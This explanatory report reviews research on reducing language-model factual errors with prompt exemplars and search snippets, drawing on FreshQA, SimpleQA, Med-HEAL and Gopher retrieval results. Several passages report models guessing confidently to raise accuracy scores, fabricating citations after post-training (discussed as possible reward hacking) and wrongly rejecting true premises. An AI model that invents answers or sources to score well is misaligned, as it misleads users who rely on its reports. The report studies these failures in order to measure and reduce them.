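# Reducing factual errors in language models with examples and search snippets in the prompt, and the side effects

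## Factual errors in language models and two corrections made in the prompt

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The text it receives, called the prompt, can include a question, an instruction or pages of documents. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training on a very large body of text and stay fixed while people use the model.

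A language model can draw on both the prompt and its parametric knowledge, which is the information stored in its weights during training. A model that receives only the question "What is the capital of France?" answers closed-book, meaning from parametric knowledge alone.

Researchers call a model's factual errors hallucinations. These are fluent statements that are false or that the source text in the prompt does not support. People can't edit a fact in a model's weights as they would in an encyclopedia, and retraining is slow and expensive, but anyone can edit the prompt. Two common additions are exemplars, which are sample inputs with their desired outputs for the model to imitate, and snippets, which are the short text extracts that a search engine shows for its results.

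### Three causes of a false answer

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the data, during training, or when the model answers. For someone who can change only the prompt, it is more useful to distinguish three cases: the model never learned the fact, the fact has changed since training, or the model learned the fact but its answer follows a false prompt anyway.

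Birthdays illustrate facts that a model never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own date of birth, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves that some errors of this kind follow from next-word training even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and split them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now set the model a sorting test, half true statements and half random errors, in which a statement passes as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

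err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv is the share of items it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern separates the right date from the others, so the sorting goes badly and err has to be large.

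For arbitrary facts like these, the bound simplifies to say that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate at least 20% of birthdays. Facts seen once matter because their share of a sample approximates the chance that the next fact encountered is missing from the sample, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem covers models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach them to withhold an answer.

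The second cause is that facts change after a model's training text ends. Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023, and a model whose training text ends in 2022 will name the kuna as its currency. *FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) tested models closed-book in April 2023 on questions whose answers typically change within a year. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, never scored above 15%, and larger models did not reliably do better than small ones. Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains because training text cannot report what happened after it was written.

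The third cause is a false premise in the prompt. A false-premise prompt is a question or sentence opening that takes something false for granted, such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" (Djokovic was not allowed to play). A correct-premise prompt is one whose assumptions are true. In most writing, a question about the round in which someone lost is followed by the name of a round, which is probably part of why models supply one. Vu and colleagues found that several models did rebut such questions once the prompt included an instruction to check the premise first, so for those questions, at least, the models did not lack the relevant fact.

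### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that does not know a fact can still abstain by saying so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models do this too rarely because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers then use these scores to tune and choose models.

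Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. Accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini higher. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores minus 56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores minus 5, both lower than the zero a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

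Several groups have since looked for the habit inside the models and in their training. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before the first word of each reply. They compared the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer with that of the strongest token that would begin an admission of ignorance. The margin between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on every test, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. They call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. That reading fits the average result, but the average does not show that a signal of unanswerability was present in each failure.

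Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make some factual errors more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models at successive stages of training and found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. It is unclear whether the reward caused the rise, because models that simply complied with requests for sources would show the same pattern. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, come closer to identifying a mechanism. They trained six open models with a reward that depended only on the final answer, then tracked false statements from reasoning that had still reached a correct answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of these rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods that training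 had never rewarded. Abstention on the rewarded falsehoods fell by 7.23%.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, dispute that incentives are the root cause of hallucination. They argue that the transformer, the design behind most language models, captures associations among tokens and must invent content where the data are sparse. On their account, only an external check on truth can eliminate hallucination, not rewards or prompts. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave a small model one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for an error. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10 points, wrong answers on hard mathematics problems fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose to 34%. Rewards can therefore reduce errors a great deal, though the model leaves more questions unanswered. Ackermann and Emanuilov may still be right that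 rewards cannot eliminate hallucination.

Warning a model in the prompt that wrong answers will be penalized has had mixed results. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the scoring rule on SimpleQA, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. The tasks may explain the difference. Mohamadi and colleagues used school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, where a model can usually reason its way to some answer, while SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts. Even on SimpleQA, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three points or more, so they were still guessing too often. A warning alone has a weak effect, which is one reason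 to put something more substantial into the prompt.

### One question, four prompts

The table shows one false-premise question with and without the two additions. The questions come from Vu and colleagues' materials, and the search snippet is invented.

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare | When did the UK adopt the euro? |
| With exemplars | Question: Who founded Amazon? Answer: Jeff Bezos. Question: In what year did bodybuilding become an Olympic sport? Answer: Bodybuilding is not an Olympic sport. Question: When did the UK adopt the euro? Answer: |
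| With snippets | Search result: "The United Kingdom kept the pound sterling and has never adopted the euro." Question: When did the UK adopt the euro? Answer: |
| With both | The two exemplars, then the search result, then the question |

The examples show what a good reply looks like, and the second shows that a good reply may contradict the question. They contain nothing about Britain or its currency, but they can help when the model has already learned the fact. The snippet supplies the fact, which helps when the model never learned it or learned a version that is now out of date. Fetching relevant text and adding it to the prompt before the model answers is called retrieval augmentation. Its success depends on what the search returns. Researchers say that retrieved text gives sufficient context when it contains enough information to support a plausible answer.

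People often also add an instruction to the prompt. A cautionary instruction warns the model that the input may be misleading. A premise check tells the model to test whether the question's assumptions are true before answering.

### What can go right and wrong

The quality of a reply depends on the kind of prompt it answers. For example, "That never happened" is the best possible reply to some questions but wrong for others.

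| Prompt | Outcome | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| False premise: "When did the UK adopt the euro?" | Rebuttal | "The UK has never adopted the euro." |
| | Acceptance | "In 2002." |
| Correct premise: "When did Croatia adopt the euro?" | Right answer | "In January 2023." |
| | Wrong answer | "In 2015." |
| | Wrongful rejection | "Croatia has not adopted the euro." |
| Unanswerable: "Which Zagreb shop took the first payment in euros?" | Abstention | "I don't know." |
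| | Premise denial | "Shops in Zagreb do not take euros." |
| | Invention | "A bakery on Ilica Street." |

Overcorrection means rejecting or "correcting" a true statement because of a measure meant to catch false ones. Here it takes the form of wrongful rejection. Premise denial looks similar, but it occurs when the model has no answer and asserts, without the knowledge to support the claim, that something named in the question does not exist or is not so. A reader could easily mistake this for caution. A model can also abstain when it could have answered. For that reason, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of errors in reasoning models, recommends that tests of training rewards count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same items.

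A program that replied to every prompt with "That question rests on a false premise" would score 100% on a test made up only of false-premise prompts, but it would be useless. Measures against false premises can push a model partly toward this behaviour and make its answers to sound questions worse. A test has to include both kinds of prompt and report the results separately to show whether a model has become better at spotting false premises or just more likely to reject any question.

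### How FreshQA scores an answer

FreshQA, the test that Vu and colleagues built, includes both. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions, which fall into four types. Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Slow-changing answers, such as the number of models Tesla sells, change over several years, and fast-changing ones, such as Brad Pitt's latest film, change within about a year. Questions of the fourth type have a false premise. The test uses 500 of the questions, 125 of each type, and the other 100 are for development. Some questions need a single fact and others need several steps. The writers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. The answer key still needs regular updating, and events can also change a question's type.

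Graders give each reply a relaxed score and a strict score. A reply passes the relaxed score if its main answer is correct, and passes the strict score only if it also contains no false or outdated details, however minor. One model correctly named Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion but credited him with a junior title he never won, so its reply passed the relaxed score and failed the strict one. If a question has a false premise, the reply must point out the error to pass either score. For example, "Zero" fails both as a reply to "How many times has Jeremy Corbyn served as Prime Minister of the UK?" Two authors independently marked the same 100 answers and agreed on 99% of relaxed and 96% of strict judgements.

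The gap between the relaxed and strict scores is a loose measure of hallucination. In April 2023, GPT-4 without search scored 46.4% on the relaxed measure and 28.6% on the strict one, but much of that gap came from outdated answers and refusals, not invented details.

Overall scores on FreshQA hide as much as those on simpler tests. A program that rejects every premise would score about 25%, because it would pass the quarter of questions with false premises and fail the rest. OpenAI's Codex also scored 25.0% on the strict measure in 2023, but it scored 31.4% on questions with valid premises and 5.6% on those with false ones.

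FreshQA has no category for unanswerable questions and gives credit only for a confident and definitive answer. GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, and these refusals scored the same as made-up answers. This scoring gives models an incentive to guess, which Kalai and his co-authors also found in most other benchmarks.

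## What exemplars teach a model, and how much they help on their own

Exemplars change a model's answers without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the text in its prompt. A prompt with a few exemplars is called few-shot, and one with only a question or an instruction is called zero-shot. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning is appealing because the expensive training is already done, so a new task needs only a few examples and the usual computation to produce an answer.

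### How a model learns from its prompt

In the euro prompt from the earlier table, questions about Amazon and bodybuilding come before the one about the UK. The model processes the exemplars and the question as one text that ends with "Answer:", and all of it affects the probabilities for what comes next. Both exemplar answers are just a name or one short sentence, which makes a short reply more likely and a long preamble less likely. One of them contradicts its question, which probably makes a contradiction more likely too.

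In symbols, if the exemplars have inputs x₁ to xₖ and answers y₁ to yₖ, and the new question is x, the model draws its answer y from

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

Without exemplars, a language model draws its output y from P(y | x), where x is the input. Adding exemplars to the prompt changes this distribution but not the model's weights, so their effect disappears if a user deletes them.

Recent models can pick up quite abstract patterns from exemplars. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests three commercial models on a puzzle in which fruit words stand for points in a network and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down and capped each reply at 16 tokens, so the models could not write out their working. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 exemplars.

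### What exemplars can and cannot convey

Exemplars convey patterns more easily than facts. Exemplars with other people's birthdays do not help a model work out Kalai's, because one person's birthday gives no information about another's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, in-context learning works when the model already contains enough knowledge to generalize from the examples. An exemplar can bring out a fact the model has stored or supply a fact directly, but the model has no access to a fact that is in neither its weights nor the prompt.

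Exemplars are much better at conveying the form of an answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, showed how much form can affect a test score. Common scoring programs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, take the last number in a reply as the answer. Without exemplars, models often put the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and the programs marked some of these correct answers wrong. Exemplars raised scores by showing the expected format. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, the prompt without exemplars did best.

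They also replaced parts of the exemplars with "xxx" under the original scoring. Accuracy fell as they masked more of the text, but exemplars that kept only the phrase "So the answer is" still helped. When they masked that phrase too, scores returned to the zero-shot level, so much of the apparent benefit had come from a few words of formatting.

The length of the sample answers also affects factual accuracy, because each extra detail in a reply could be wrong. An exemplar can also show that objecting is allowed, as the bodybuilding one does, or that abstaining is allowed, if its answer is "I don't know". Neither kind shows the model which new questions to treat the same way. A model can reject a false premise correctly only if it has the relevant fact, and it can abstain at the right moment only if it has some internal signal that it lacks the answer. The signal that Nguyen and colleagues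 measured was far from reliable.

### Exemplars without search on FreshQA

The FreshQA results from April 2023 show what exemplars can elicit from a model and where they stop helping. Vu and colleagues ran closed-book tests on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that had not gone through post-training. Their exemplars were five ordinary question-and-answer pairs that other researchers had used for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They also tried step-by-step prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

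| Questions | Scoring | No exemplars | Exemplars | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct premise, knowledge from before 2022 | Strict | 20.6% | 56.7% | 47.5% |
| | Relaxed | 34.8% | 56.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct premise, knowledge from 2022 or later | Strict | 2.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| | Relaxed | 4.7% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| False premise | Strict | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| | Relaxed | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

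On the older facts, exemplars raised strict accuracy by 36.1 points and step-by-step prompting raised it by 26.9. Exemplars also raised relaxed accuracy by 21.9 points, which means that PaLM gave the right main answer to many more questions. It must already have had much of that knowledge in its weights, since five trivia questions could hardly have supplied it. The other 14.2 points of the strict gain came from narrowing the gap between the relaxed and strict scores. Vu and colleagues attribute much of that gap to false details and to defects of form, such as conversational filler and stray end-of-turn markers, so part of the strict gain came from tidier output.

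Step-by-step prompting did better than plain exemplars on the relaxed score but worse on the strict one. Writing out the reasoning helped PaLM reach more correct answers, but also gave it more chances to make false statements.

The gain from exemplars grew with the size of the model. On the same older questions, strict accuracy rose by 8.6 points for the PaLM model with 8 billion parameters and by 19.2 points for the one with 62 billion. For T5 Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, accuracy on all of FreshQA fell from 2.6% to 0.8%. One would expect this pattern if exemplars mainly bring out stored knowledge, although larger models may also be better at following the format of a prompt.

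On questions that require knowledge from 2022 or later, PaLM reached only 8.1% with exemplars. Its training data ended in 2021, so for most of these questions it had little relevant knowledge that exemplars could help it recall.

With exemplars, PaLM rebutted about one false-premise question in 125 on the strict score, the same as without them. Ordinary trivia pairs always follow a question with an answer and never with an objection, so they probably teach a model to answer rather than object. PaLM's result doesn't prove this, because its score was already close to zero without exemplars and had almost no room to fall. PaLM may also have been unable to object under any prompt. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rebutted between 25.8% and 42.7% of the false-premise questions without exemplars, and Vu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained them to do so. A fair test of the idea needs exemplars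 that reject false statements.

Post-trained models already perform better without exemplars, so exemplars have less to add. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 200 factual claims to check. It got 80.5% right with no exemplars, 81.5% with 100, 86.5% with 200 and 85.5% with 300. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.5% with 200 exemplars. The six-point gain in fact-checking amounts to 12 claims, and the paper's significance tests do not include it. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the model wrongly rejected more claims.

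A program that picked the five most similar exemplars for each claim from a pool of 200 also reached 86.5%. This requires a much shorter prompt than sending 200 exemplars with every claim. However, a closely related exemplar might provide a useful fact as well as demonstrate the task.

### Whether the answers in exemplars need to be correct

If exemplars mostly convey form, a wrong answer in the right form might work almost as well as a right one. Min and colleagues started a debate about this in 2022. Cheng and colleagues summarize Min and colleagues' position as the view that exemplars mainly provide information about distribution, not meaning. They show what sort of input to expect and what sort of answer to give. The analysis covered only classification, in which a model picks a label from a short list. A model sorting film reviews into "positive" and "negative" can already tell praise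 from complaint, so it mostly needs to see which labels to use.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when they damaged the exemplars given to three Qwen2.5 models. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled the words or masked everything. In most settings accuracy barely changed, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of each exemplar missing. But under the corrected scoring, intact exemplars gave these models little or no benefit, so damaging them could not lower accuracy much. Scrambled exemplars also differ from false ones, because a model can ignore gibberish but could imitate a clear and confident wrong answer.

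For factual questions, there is evidence that the content of exemplars matters beyond whether their answers are correct. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) sorted exemplars by whether the model could answer them from its own parametric knowledge. Exemplars it could not answer lowered its accuracy on new questions. The researchers suggest that such exemplars may encourage the model to hallucinate instead of searching what it knows. This makes sense because a model without the fact sees a question followed by a plausible name that nothing in its weights supports. By this reasoning, even a correct exemplar can encourage guessing. However, a mixture of known and unknown exemplars worked best, so it is better not to remove every unfamiliar fact.

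An exemplar's label can matter too. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With a single exemplar, most models' accuracy depended significantly on its label, and exemplars in which the second sentence did follow worked best. A few exemplars that covered every label did about as well as a larger set, or better. Someone writing exemplars for factual questions might reasonably include at least one sound question with its answer and one question with a false premise and its rebuttal.

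False exemplars carry a further risk when they cover the same subject as the question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 favors information in its prompt over its parametric knowledge when the two conflict. An exemplar is part of the prompt, so a false statement in one could reappear in the answer. Correctness therefore probably matters most when an exemplar's facts bear on the new question, and least when the model only has to choose among familiar labels.

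### Exemplars made from past errors

Some researchers have tried to make exemplars more informative by pairing right answers with wrong ones, to show a model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, collected mistakes from BioMistral-7B, a medical model, on 962 questions about the discharge summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. It got 348 wrong. In one case it gave a patient's hemoglobin readings correctly as 9.0 and 11.6, then concluded that the level had not improved. For each new question, a program found a stored case with a similar discharge summary and added it to the prompt in one of three forms:

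- a correct exemplar, with a question and a good answer
- an incorrect exemplar, with a wrong answer followed by its correction
- a contrastive exemplar, with a corrected mistake followed by a separate good answer

The researchers tested five open models this way. GPT-4o graded the answers. In an earlier check, its grades matched the majority view of three medical students on 94 of 100 sample cases.

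| Model | No exemplar | Correct | Incorrect with correction | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

Thirteen of the 15 scores were lower with exemplars than the same model's score without them, and the other two rose by less than one point. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between rounds of testing, so the safest conclusion is that the exemplars made little difference. BioMistral had the largest drop. It can process only about 4,000 tokens at once, and a long discharge summary leaves little room for anything else.

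The task may explain the result, because each answer is in the patient's own notes and an exemplar about another patient contains none of that information. Seeing one misread blood test also does little to help a model spot where it will misread the next one.

Liao and colleagues got better results from self-critique, in which the model looks for the most serious error in its own first answer. If it finds one, it writes a new answer with its diagnosis and a retrieved exemplar in the prompt, then checks whether the new answer is better. Qwen2.5's score rose from 88.7% to 92.6% and DeepSeek-R1-8B's from 76.9% to 81.9%. The procedure took roughly two to four times as long as generating a single answer.

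Some of the self-critique figures conflict. In the comparison of methods, BioMistral's score falls from 53.8% to 50.8%. In the paper's main results, which adjust for GPT-4o's grading errors, it rises from 48.1% to 50.4%. The adjustment rescales all scores in the same way and keeps their order, so it cannot explain the conflict. The published comparison also has no self-critique run without an exemplar, so it doesn't show how much the exemplar contributed.

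Contrastive exemplars did much better in an earlier experiment. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) started from a system that retrieves two short Wikipedia passages for each question and passes them to Mistral 7B, an open model. The contrastive version retrieved a similar question with one correct and one incorrect answer instead of the Wikipedia passages. The researchers scored replies with FActScore, which breaks each reply into single claims and checks them.

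| Prompt | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 52.75 | 64.58 |
| With Wikipedia passages | 53.85 | 63.73 |
| With one contrastive exemplar | 57.00 | 74.44 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects. The gain on MMLU is more than ten points over the Wikipedia version, but the researchers took the exemplars from the same tests they used to measure the gain. Although the system withheld the question being tested, the similar questions it used as exemplars could still contain related facts. These exemplars also showed the model how the correct answers are worded.

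The incorrect answers account for only part of the improvement. Li and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer. On MMLU, it rose from 8.91 with Wikipedia passages to 18.96 with a correct exemplar alone, and to 23.87 when they added an incorrect answer. About two thirds of the gain came without an incorrect answer in the prompt. However, imitating the style of the reference answers can also raise ROUGE-L, and Li and colleagues report no FActScore for correct exemplars alone.

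The two experiments are compatible if contrastive exemplars help mainly when they share facts or wording with the questions. In Med-HEAL, the stored cases concerned different patients, and the grader scored answers on meaning rather than matching words. This setup is closer to ordinary use, because users usually don't have a set of correct answers to closely related questions.

### Exemplars and reasoning models

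Reasoning models learn during training to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Earlier models needed exemplars or an instruction to do this. Studies from 2025, mostly on mathematics, reach opposite conclusions about whether exemplars still help reasoning models.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that exemplars lowered accuracy. For each test problem, they chose the most similar examples from a collection of 114,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, one exemplar reduced the accuracy of five open models by roughly 6 to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the drops were 1 to 5% with one exemplar and 4 to 8% with three. Some of the models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain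 their losses.

The researchers identified two kinds of failure. Sometimes a model treated a similar problem as the same problem and copied steps or even the answer from the exemplar. In other cases it failed to carry over a useful method. For example, one exemplar solved a problem by listing every pair of neighbors that the rules forbade. In the new problem, people chose chairs, and nobody could have people sitting on both sides. The model should have listed neighboring chairs and ruled out three occupied chairs in a row, but it skipped the listing and wrongly ruled out two in a row.

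In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after testing seven open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. Either exemplars or the instruction "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the AIME 2024 problems with no exemplars, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five.

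The low starting point makes these gains hard to interpret. Without exemplars, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 6.7%, but an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%. The two larger models received a bare prompt in the form "Question: … Answer:", while the smallest received the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". The smallest model is unlikely to be the best of the three at math, so the bare prompt probably lowered the other two scores. Without exemplars, the largest model also averaged 414 interruptions such as "Wait, …" per problem, which suggests that it was stuck in a loop. Five exemplars reduced that average to 2.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which started with a higher score, five exemplars lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 23.3%.

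Both groups tested DeepSeek's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the choice of model alone does not explain the disagreement. A better explanation is that exemplars help a model whose prompt has left it without a suitable format and hinder one that is already reasoning well. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the scoring corrected, exemplars clearly improved the mathematics of old or very weak models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, but not that of stronger ones. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without exemplars, and OpenAI advises against step-by-step prompts for its own reasoning models.

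These experiments are weaker evidence about factual questions. In mathematics, a model can go wrong by copying the method from a similar problem, but an exemplar such as "Who founded Amazon? Jeff Bezos" has no method to copy. The harm may depend on the task, since the losses on GPQA were smaller. Testing directly whether short exemplars hurt factual accuracy would require giving current reasoning models closed-book factual questions with and without them.

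Wang and colleagues also found ways to reduce the damage. If z is the model's working, y its answer, x the question and D the set of exemplars, then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Exemplars can therefore mislead the model both while it reasons and while it writes the answer. Removing them after the reasoning stage, so that the last term becomes p(y | x, z), worked better than keeping one exemplar throughout but slightly worse than using none. In a longer procedure, the model compares the exemplar's problem with the new one, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the exemplar's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34.0% to 48.0%, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points.

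## How search snippets are added to the prompt, and how much they help

Exemplars barely helped PaLM with recent facts, because its weights did not contain those facts. A search engine can supply them. Earlier systems needed extra training to use retrieved text well, but two projects avoided this by putting the text in the prompt. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, gave paragraphs from web pages to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A year later, Vu and colleagues built FreshPrompt, which gives a model the snippets from a page of Google results.

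### From the question to the prompt

The two systems go through the same steps but make different choices at most of them.

| Step | Lazaridou and colleagues | FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Form the query | The question, word for word | The question, word for word |
| Collect results | The top 20 web pages | Google's ordinary results and the extra boxes around them |
| Extract text | Paragraphs of six sentences | Snippets, each with its source, date and title |
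| Select and order | The 50 paragraphs most similar to the question, each in a prompt of its own | The newest 5 results for GPT-3.5 or 10 for GPT-4, oldest first, in one prompt |
| Add exemplars | 15 | 5 |
| Generate | Four answers per paragraph, then a choice among all 200 | One answer |

Using the question as the query works well when the question names its subject, but less well when it describes something without naming it. A question about how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* had will share most of its words with a page about the show. By contrast, one question in HotpotQA, a test that requires several steps of reasoning, asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who ruled Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. The 50 selected paragraphs contained the right answer for 85.0% of the simpler questions in a test called Natural Questions, but for only 55.5% in HotpotQA.

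Whole pages did not fit in the prompt. The ones that Lazaridou and colleagues collected averaged 2,056 words, and Gopher could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the exemplars. Their program therefore cut each page into paragraphs and ranked these with TF-IDF, a method that turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that text and rare in others. If **q** and **p** are the lists for the question and a paragraph, their similarity is

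sim(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

A paragraph ranks high when it shares distinctive words with the question. Because the method compares words rather than meanings, it can give a low rank to a paragraph that answers the question in different words.

FreshPrompt doesn't have to select text from each page because Google has already chosen an extract. It copies the extract into a standard layout with the page's source, date and title, and the words Google highlighted. It also collects the answer box (a direct answer that Google sometimes shows above the results), facts from Google's knowledge graph, related questions that other people have searched for, and replies from question-and-answer sites. It sorts everything by date, with the newest item last, closest to the question, to encourage the model to rely on recent information.

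In both systems, the examples come first in the prompt and include their own evidence, so they show the model how to use retrieved text as well as how to answer. Lazaridou and colleagues built each example from a passage known to contain the answer, followed by the question and the answer. Putting the question before the passage gave worse results on every test. Each FreshPrompt example contains a question, a list of search results, brief reasoning about which results are relevant and current, and an answer.

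### Choosing among 200 answers

A prompt with only one paragraph produces a poor answer if that paragraph is irrelevant. Lazaridou and colleagues dealt with this by running Gopher on each of the 50 paragraphs separately and then scoring the answers. This takes far more computing than FreshPrompt, which calls the model once.

The simplest score is p(a | q, pᵢ), the probability that the model gives to answer a given question q and paragraph pᵢ. But a model may give a high probability to anything it can copy from the paragraph. With this score, accuracy on Natural Questions started to fall once the number of paragraphs passed a certain point, probably because each new paragraph added more wrong answers to copy.

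Other scores also take into account whether the paragraph suits the question. One adds up the evidence for an answer across all paragraphs and gives more weight to those that resemble the question:

p(a | q) = Σᵢ p(pᵢ | q) × p(a | q, pᵢ)

Here p(pᵢ | q) comes from the TF-IDF similarity. Another score, called the noisy channel, uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the answer:

p(a | q, pᵢ) = p(q | a, pᵢ) × p(a | pᵢ) / p(q | pᵢ)

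The term p(q | a, pᵢ) measures how likely the question is given the answer and the paragraph. Suppose the question is about the second season of *Breaking Bad*, but the model copies "13" from a paragraph about the third. The question is unlikely given that paragraph and answer, so the answer gets a lower score.

The best results came from a product of experts, which multiplies these probabilities. The researchers tuned the weight of each one on a tenth of the data. To reduce computation, they used a model with 7 billion parameters for every probability except p(a | q, pᵢ).

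The table gives Gopher's results. FEVER is a fact-checking test with three possible verdicts, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine unrelated facts, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater.

| Prompt and selection | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, one answer | 21.7 | 20.7 | 44.5 | 61.0 |
| One Google paragraph, one answer | 23.1 | 24.5 | 52.2 | 61.1 |
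| Closed-book, best of 200 answers | 25.8 | 21.2 | 44.5 | 61.0 |
| 50 Google paragraphs, simplest score | 32.7 | 26.3 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| 50 Google paragraphs, product of experts | 38.4 | 30.3 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| A passage known to hold the answer, best of 200 | 61.7 | 54.8 | 66.6 | 80.4 |

On Natural Questions, one paragraph from Google raised the score by only 1.4 points. With 200 answers to choose from in each case, Google's paragraphs added 6.9 points over closed-book answering, and the better scoring method added another 5.7. Almost half of the 12.6-point gain therefore came from choosing better among answers the model had already produced.

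Gopher also missed many answers that were in its prompts. The right answer appeared in the 50 paragraphs for 85.0% of these questions, but the system gave it for only 38.4%. Even when given a passage known to contain the answer, it scored only 61.7%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because exact-match scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs.

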